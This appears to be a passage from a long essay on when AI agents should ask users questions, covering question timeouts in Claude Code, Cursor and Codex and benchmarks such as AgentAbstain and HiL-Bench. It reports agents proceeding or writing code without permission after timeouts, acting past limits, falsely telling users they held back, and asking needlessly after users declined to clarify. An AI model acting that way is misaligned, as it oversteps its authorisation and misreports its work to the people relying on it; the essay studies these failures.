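| With a plan | Flight, hotel and budget in one message | The user may approve the whole without noticing a part |
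| Midway | The direct fare has risen to $700. Still want it? | The job halts if the user is away |
| At the end | Aisle or window seat? | A mistake may already have spread |

Asking the user to approve a plan works well for a trip, because the choices depend on one another and the agent can search before it spends any money. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they consider the plans they are shown.

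If a plan lists only "flight, $320, one stop", the traveller can only accept or reject it. Adding "a direct flight costs $500" lets the traveller choose between the two. A plan can't list every alternative the agent passed over, but it should include those where the right choice depends on the traveller's preferences.

Approval also covers only what the plan described. If the fare rises from $320 to $410 before the agent pays, the traveller hasn't agreed to the new price, so the agent has to stop and ask again. The agent can avoid stopping for smaller increases by including a limit in the plan, such as "up to $350".

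Other choices come up only during the work. *Let a Codex skill raise a modal* gives the example of a programming agent that finds a failing test and must decide which number is correct. The agent can't know, because "the right number's in your head, not the repo" (the project's files). It picks the number that makes the test pass and delivers a program with a bug. At the time, Codex could ask the user structured questions only while planning, so it couldn't ask one when the doubt arose.

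Asking several questions in one message interrupts the user less often. Suppose a traveller loses 4 points for each interruption and 1 point for each question they answer. They lose 15 points if the assistant sends three questions separately, but only 7 if it sends them together. Grouping the questions is worthwhile if the early ones can wait. The assistant can leave questions about the seat and meal until the end, but by then it would be too late to ask about the flight.

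### Sixty seconds without an answer

An agent that asks questions partway through a task has to allow for the user being away. Claude Code used to handle this by stopping. Anthropic's developer documentation describes both clarifying questions and permission requests as pausing the work until a response arrives.

On 1 July 2026 the company released version 2.1.198, which changed this for clarifying questions. If nobody responded within 60 seconds, the program told the model that the user might be away from the keyboard, and the model carried on. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, reproduces part of one such session, in which Claude wrote after a minute without a reply that the user had stepped away, said it would proceed with its best judgment and set out a plan.

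The release notes didn't mention the change. Alders had Claude Code reconstruct what happened next from public records, and advises readers to check anything important in the result. A user reported the problem early on 2 July, and within an hour another had posted an undocumented setting that controlled the delay. Version 2.1.199 came out the same day with 24 listed changes, none of them about the timer. Version 2.1.200 followed on 3 July, and Anthropic wrote in its notes that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default". The report of the problem eventually received 143 comments and 384 approving reactions.

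Alders asks whether people now have to take their laptops to the kitchen while they make a sandwich. Someone who runs several agents may get two questions in the same minute. If an agent guesses wrong, it uses up paid computing time before anyone notices, and an agent that is deploying software could do more damage.

On Hacker News, Thariq took responsibility for the change and apologised. The timer was his attempt to help users who had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Colleagues at Anthropic had liked it. He accepted that it should have been optional from the start and mentioned in the release notes. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion [the question tool] to be a safety gate", but that some users had come to rely on it as one.

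The problem he was trying to solve is real. One user replied that they had left Claude running on what they hoped would be an hours-long job, and returned to find that it had asked a question near the beginning and done nothing since. Another pointed out that people outside Anthropic are less used to running agents unsupervised for long periods, which may explain why the staff's reaction was a poor guide to everyone else's.

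But the timer didn't address the reason for asking. If an agent stops because the user's answer is worth more than its best guess, a minute of silence means only that the answer will take longer, and the guess is no better than before. The agent in Alders's session also went from "may be away" to saying that the user had stepped away, though someone who is silent for a minute may still be reading.

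A fixed timer is likely to do the most harm on the most important questions. People in Krijnen and colleagues' experiments put off important decisions. If users of an agent do the same, they will answer a question about a file name within a minute but still be thinking about one that affects the whole project when the timer runs out. In *askTool timeout should be disableable*, a Cursor user complains of feeling anxious even when at the computer, because the program might skip the questions at any moment.

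Since version 2.1.200, the timer runs only for users who turn it on. They can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*). A project's shared settings can't turn it on for everyone who works on the project.

According to Tsukuboshi, the program takes whichever option is selected when the timer runs out. The selected option is therefore the default, and a model that lists the options in an arbitrary order may be choosing arbitrarily. A designer who keeps such a timer should have the agent put its safest option in the selected position and label it as what will happen if the user doesn't answer.

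Users can also tell the agent that they will be away. One user who replied to Thariq got good results by telling Claude, in effect, that they were going to make dinner and it should work alone for the next two hours. This user has delegated the smaller choices for a stated period, which gives the agent a much better reason to continue than a minute without typing.

### Questions that let the work go on

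Cursor, like Claude Code, had a timer on its agent's questions. In February 2026 a user reported in the discussion *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent's questions had timed out during planning and the agent had then written code without permission. Someone replied that this was a known issue and recommended answering before the time ran out.

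Codex also had a timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, explains that the model can attach a time limit to a question, after which the program may pick an answer. Users saw this happen after 60 seconds during planning, and their request for a setting to turn it off was still open at the end of July. Mercer suggests instructing the model not to set a limit. Some users found that the model sometimes set one anyway, so the guide also includes a small program that removes the limit from each question.

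In September OpenAI began testing a different approach. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent sends one or more questions, with suggested answers if it has any.
2. The program confirms at once that it has accepted the questions, and the agent carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answers.
3. The user sees a count of waiting questions and can open, answer or skip them.
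4. The program passes any answers to the agent at a later step, and the agent takes up the parts it had left.

OpenAI's release notes for version 0.153.4 confirm that Codex has such questions, which the notes call asynchronous, and that the model should use them only when the tool is available in the session. Vaughan reports that a new question still shows a countdown, which disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing. This is better than a timer that runs whether or not the user is there.

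This design removes much of the conflict behind the July change, because the agent no longer has to choose between stopping a long job and guessing. It works only if the agent can tell which parts of the job depend on the answer. An agent that misjudges this could spend an hour building on the assumption it had asked about. Vaughan recommends that the agent keep using the older kind of question, which halts the work, when the whole next step depends on the reply or when the agent is about to destroy something.

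### What to do when nobody answers

The right response to silence depends on what the agent would do next, so a single timer for every question can't be right. Four cases cover most of what happens in a booking:

| Situation | Response to silence | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| The next step needs the answer and is hard to undo | Wait, and send a reminder if time is short | Both fares are non-refundable, so the agent buys neither |
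| Other parts of the task don't need the answer | Continue with those parts | Both flights land on the same day, so the agent books the hotel but leaves the airport transfer |
| The user has authorised the step and can undo it in time | Take a default and report it | Both fares are refundable for 24 hours, so the agent books the cheaper one and gives the deadline for cancelling |
| The user has reserved or never authorised the step, or the answer can no longer help | Stop that part and explain why | The agent leaves the client meeting where it is, or reports that both flights have sold out |

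Waiting is not free, since the cheap fare may disappear. The earlier scores show when it is worth the risk. Suppose the traveller is 60 percent likely to be thrifty, and q is the chance that the cheap flight sells out before they answer. A thrifty traveller would then have to take the direct flight, which scores 60 instead of 100. The expected score of waiting is:

100 − 0.6 × 40 × q = 100 − 24q

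If the booking can't be changed, booking the cheap flight scores 80, so the agent should wait unless the fare is more than 83 percent likely to sell out. If the traveller is certain to notice a wrong booking and loses only 10 points by changing it, booking scores 96, and the agent should wait only if the fare is less than 17 percent likely to sell out. If the traveller would notice a mistake only half the time, the agent should wait if that likelihood is below 50 percent.

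A refundable ticket gives the agent a good reason to book without an answer, provided the traveller reads the booking message before the cancellation deadline. The agent should put that deadline at the top of the message, still treat the original question as unanswered, and not take continued silence as satisfaction. It also helps to state the default in the question: "If I don't hear from you by six, I'll book the $320 flight, which you can cancel until noon tomorrow."

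Mercer recommends a stricter rule. If the user is away, the agent may take the narrowest option for choices about what to read, but it must wait for explicit approval before any purchase, deletion or outside message. This rule makes sense for an agent whose user often misses its reports. But a traveller who has already asked for a booking they can cancel for free could lose the cheap fare while the agent waits for approval, even though a mistaken booking would be easy to correct.

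The calculation applies only to steps the traveller has authorised. Announcing a default doesn't give the agent permission, because the traveller may never have seen the message. If the agent writes that it will move the client meeting unless it hears otherwise by six, and the traveller doesn't reply, the agent should leave the meeting where it is.

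## Testing whether an assistant asks at the right times

A designer who has decided when an assistant should ask, and what it should do if nobody replies, still has to test whether it behaves that way. An assistant can get many tasks right despite poor judgement about when to ask, so counting correct results is not a sufficient test.

### Why finishing the task proves little

Suppose 100 travellers send the Lisbon request, 60 of them thrifty and 40 hurried, and nothing in their files shows which is which. An agent that never asks and always books the $320 flight gets 60 bookings right. If a test scores only the booking, the agent gets the same score on those 60 as one that asked first. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticize most tests of programming agents for this, because they supply complete instructions and reward only the result.

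Counting finished tasks can also hide harm. *AM-Bench* has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions are ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the limits were unclear, the share of tasks that agents finished was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits was 73 points lower.

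Testing whether an agent asks at the right times requires pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that determines whether it should ask. Counting its questions isn't enough, because an agent that asks on every task never misses a case where it should. In one pair, the agent has to book travel, and the employer's policy requires the cheapest fare in the first task but not in the second. The agent should book in the first and ask in the second. An agent that pesters the user by always asking, or guesses by always booking, still gets one of the two right, so its habit can look like good judgement if only that task is tested.

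### The AgentAbstain pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in one respect, such as a detail missing from the request, an altered record or a missing tool. The agent should act in one version and abstain in the other, by refusing or asking for clarification before it takes the critical action.

The changes give the agent eight kinds of reasons to stop. The Lisbon examples in this table are invented, and the last column shows the average result across the 17 models tested.

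| Reason to stop | Lisbon example | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The request gives no return date | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my flight" could mean change it or cancel it | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions require different arrival dates | 33% |
| High stakes | The purchase would empty the travel account | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no means of paying | 67% |
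| Tool failure | The airline's fare check stops working | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different conference dates | 28% |
| Risk found during the work | Changing one flight would cancel the return | 55% |

The agent can detect the first five from the request and its list of tools, but it discovers the last three only after starting work. Models noticed missing or broken tools fairly often and contradictions much less often, regardless of when they could first be detected, so this timing did not predict which pairs were hard.

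The agents worked in 42 sandboxes, which are sealed environments with invented data and working tools. Of the 541 tools, 176 could change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. To score each run, Liu and colleagues checked the record of tool calls for critical actions and had another model judge whether the agent's final message refused or asked. Both checks had to agree if the task was to change something, but the judge's verdict decided if the task was only to produce a report. Software generated all the tasks, and three people who reviewed 100 of the pairs each rated between 94 and 98 percent of them as well designed.

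An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random scores at most 25 percent on average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
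| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models scored almost the same overall but had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead too often, while Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more reliable at stopping than at acting. Being better at the tasks didn't make models better at judging when to stop: a model that completed a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the paired version that called for stopping.

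In runs where the agents should have stopped, they stopped and explained why 59.9 percent of the time. In 17.8 percent, they took no critical action but never told the user that anything was wrong. In 19.7 percent, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6 percent, the most alarming cases, the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller with no flight.

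In the three kinds of task where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74 percent of the agents' failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. Agents were no more careful when they could do damage, abstaining correctly on 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of those that required only a report.

AgentAbstain gives a refusal and a clarifying question the same credit, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can ask a useful question. It also makes little allowance for the response that Wen and colleagues label Assume, in which the agent states an assumption and carries on. That may be the best response when the agent is booking a ticket that the traveller can cancel for free.

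### After an unhelpful reply

AgentAbstain doesn't test what an agent does with the answer to its question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models ask again at the right times. Earlier tests, such as CLAMBER (2024), covered only a single exchange.

Luo and colleagues wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each conversation with six kinds of simulated user. One gives precise answers, one is vague, one changes the subject, one contradicts itself, one gets facts wrong and one declines to clarify. At each turn, the model must either ask a clarifying question or answer the request. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal to clarify, and generally ask again after the other four.

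The ten models chose correctly 77 percent of the time on the first turn, 54 percent on the second and 49 percent on the third. The decline was steepest for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which fell from 87 to 21 percent. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as a conversation goes on.

When users declined to clarify, assistants usually erred by asking again. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this so often that it responded correctly to only 14.5 percent of refusals, compared with 95.5 percent of vague replies. A traveller who answers "just book something" has left the choice to the assistant, and asking another question ignores that.

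Averaging over all six kinds of user hides this problem. The model should ask four of the six another question, so one that always asked on the second turn would be correct about two-thirds of the time. The ten models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Results for current models

The most recent results come from HiL-Bench, the Scale AI test whose early scores were low. Trinh and colleagues took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential details in each. An agent usually discovers a gap only after it has worked for a while. It can then ask a simulated colleague, who supplies the detail if the question is about a real gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

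In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks when it had all the details, but only 39 percent when it had to ask for them. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69 to 9 percent. Sometimes it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Models have improved greatly since then. These are some of the scores from the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page as it stood on 5 December 2026:

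| Model | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% |

The margins of error are four to six points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in how Scale AI runs the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent in the ranking, while its original combined score was 24 percent. Still, the two models that led AgentAbstain are now far behind, so AgentAbstain's best score of 59.5 percent is probably out of date too.

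The ranking doesn't show whether the leaders ask sparingly. Every task has gaps in it, and an agent can pass after asking any number of pointless questions. Trinh and colleagues therefore also calculate a score called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

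If a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80 percent, its precision is 8 percent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. The score falls when an agent floods the user with questions, and developers can use it in training, like the rewards described earlier. But it weighs needless questions against missed ones in a fixed way, no matter how much trouble either causes the user.

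### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose a designer tests two assistants on 100 tasks, of which 30 need a question. Assistant A asks on 60 tasks, including 28 of the 30 that need it. Assistant B asks on 15, including 14 of the 30. Whenever either assistant fails to ask a needed question, it guesses wrong.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless questions | 32 | 1 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 16 |
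| Correct decisions about asking | 66 | 83 |
| Ask-F1 | 62% | 62% |
| Loss if a wrong guess costs 20 | 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 | 15 + 16 × 20 = 335 |
| Loss if a wrong guess costs 2 | 60 + 2 × 2 = 64 | 15 + 16 × 2 = 47 |

Assistants A and B have equal Ask-F1 scores, and B makes a larger share of correct decisions, a measure *CLEAT* reports for its methods. But if an assistant loses 1 point for each question and 20 for each wrong guess, B loses more than three times as many points as A. If a wrong guess loses only 2 points, B does better. They tie when the penalty for a wrong guess is about 3.2 times the penalty for a question. No single rate of asking is best for both kinds of user, since A might suit someone who books non-refundable flights and B someone who wants files renamed.

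A useful comparison is with assistants that use no judgement and either always ask or never ask. If a wrong guess loses 20 points, asking on all 100 tasks loses 100 points, the same as A, which asks 40 fewer questions but makes two wrong guesses. If a wrong guess loses 2 points, never asking loses 60 points, which is fewer than A loses. An assistant with perfect judgement would ask 30 questions and lose 30 points in either case.

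The result also depends on how often a question is needed. If only 5 tasks in 100 need one, and both assistants keep the same error rates, A loses about 55 points and B about 57 at the higher penalty. In a paired test, half the tasks need a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. A designer should therefore take the two error rates from the test, but use data from real users to estimate how often a question is needed.

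### What happens in real use

Anthropic published one of the largest studies of such use in February 2026. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic examined half a million occasions when Claude Code finished a turn and half a million when its users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
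|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up an unclear or unfinished request | 13% | They could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for logins or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
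| To seek approval for an action | 11% | They had changed their minds about what they wanted | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops were to offer a choice or clarify a request, while 11 percent were to ask for approval. As tasks became more complex, Claude's questions increased faster than users' interruptions.

Experienced users gave Claude more freedom and also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up after ten, and may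 give Claude harder tasks. Manual approval was also the default at the time, though Anthropic changed that on most plans in August.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An assistant with good judgement would ask more questions on complex tasks, but so would one that asked at random every few minutes, because complex tasks take longer. The records also omit questions Claude should have asked but didn't, unless the user noticed and interrupted. Some of the 32 percent of interruptions that supplied context or corrections may be such cases.

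A designer could have people review a sample of sessions and mark where the agent should have asked a question but didn't. The reviewers would need to read the stretches where the agent kept working as well as the places where it stopped.

### Simulated users who always answer

Most tests of when an assistant asks questions use a language model to play the user, because thousands of runs with real people would be slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much difference this makes. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent.

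The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and volunteered more of the necessary details. They were also politer and wrote more; 29 percent of the people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to them got worse.

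*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an agent could pass a test and still work badly for those speakers.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests several kinds of exchange between agents and users, provides some contrary evidence. Reviewers read 312 simulated replies and found only 4 that a person would not plausibly have given. But a plausible reply is not necessarily typical. A real traveller might also answer carelessly or leave the question until the next day, and the testers who approved most of Anthropic's planted commands show how little attention people may pay.

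*AM-Bench* doesn't use simulated replies. When an agent asks a question, nobody answers, and the researchers estimate the value of an answer from the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. This estimate also assumes an ideal user, one who would have supplied every missing detail. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

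Clarifying questions can also lead users to spend less time checking the assistant's answers, and a test that ends when the user replies to the question can miss this. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. People felt better understood and more satisfied when it asked. They also spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a limit they had explicitly set.

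They were especially likely to accept an error in the part of the decision they had been asked about. Suppose an agent asks whether the traveller prefers a direct flight, then books one that is over budget. The traveller may be less likely to notice than if the agent had gone over budget on the hotel. A question can therefore make a later mistake more harmful, and the calculation for assistants A and B leaves this out.

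### Instructions that give the gap away

HiL-Bench instructs the agent to ask an available, knowledgeable person about anything it can't work out. ClarifyMT-Bench requires the model to choose between asking and answering at every turn. Both setups remind the model that information may be missing, which a traveller's request usually doesn't do.

Such reminders can have a large effect. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, added a stage before each task in which the agent had to look for anything unclear and ask about it. With this stage, agents asked many more questions and discovered many more of the user's preferences. A designer could reasonably put the same stage into a product, but the resulting score doesn't apply to products that lack it.

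With access to more of the user's history, the agents stopped asking about things it already answered, but they got no better at recognising what was still unresolved. For example, a travel-booking agent with years of past bookings might stop asking about aisle seats but still fail to ask about the layover.

Across the systems in *AM-Bench*, the rate of clarifying questions varied more between harnesses (the software surrounding the model) than between models. A designer should therefore test the finished product with the instructions it will use, rather than rely on a published score for the model.

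### People who want to be asked more, or less

Tests normally have a single correct answer for each task, but users disagree about when they want to be asked. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people preferred a personalised assistant's reply to an ordinary one's 62 percent of the time. They tended to care about the same things, such as timing and how much the assistant did on its own, but often wanted opposite behaviour.

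Changing the penalty for a question can reverse a ranking, just as changing the penalty for a mistake can. If a wrong guess still loses 20 points, Assistant A loses less than B only when the penalty for each question is below about 6.2 points. A surgeon between operations might set it at 10, and then A loses 640 points and B loses 470. Someone planning a holiday for fun might enjoy the questions, so their penalty could be much lower.

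One person's wishes also vary between situations and over time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can learn them, using four simulated users based on television characters. Each user had preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as how much it does without asking. In about a third of cases, the user wanted something different at work than in private life. For instance, a user might let the assistant act alone on office tasks but want to confirm any message to family. Over four months of simulated use, five of each user's preferences changed after something went wrong.

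The users never stated these preferences directly, so the assistants had to infer them from reactions. Three of the four memory systems did no better than having no memory. The fourth, which stored notes in files, chose correctly more often but applied preferences from one part of life to the other. Even when an assistant had the right preference available, it often reverted to its default behavior.

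A test could allow for these differences by pairing the same task with several users, each with a stated attitude to interruptions, and scoring the assistant by how much an unnecessary question or a wrong guess would bother that user. With the two Lisbon flights, the assistant would pass if it asked the traveller who likes to choose, and booked one without asking when the traveller had said "you pick".
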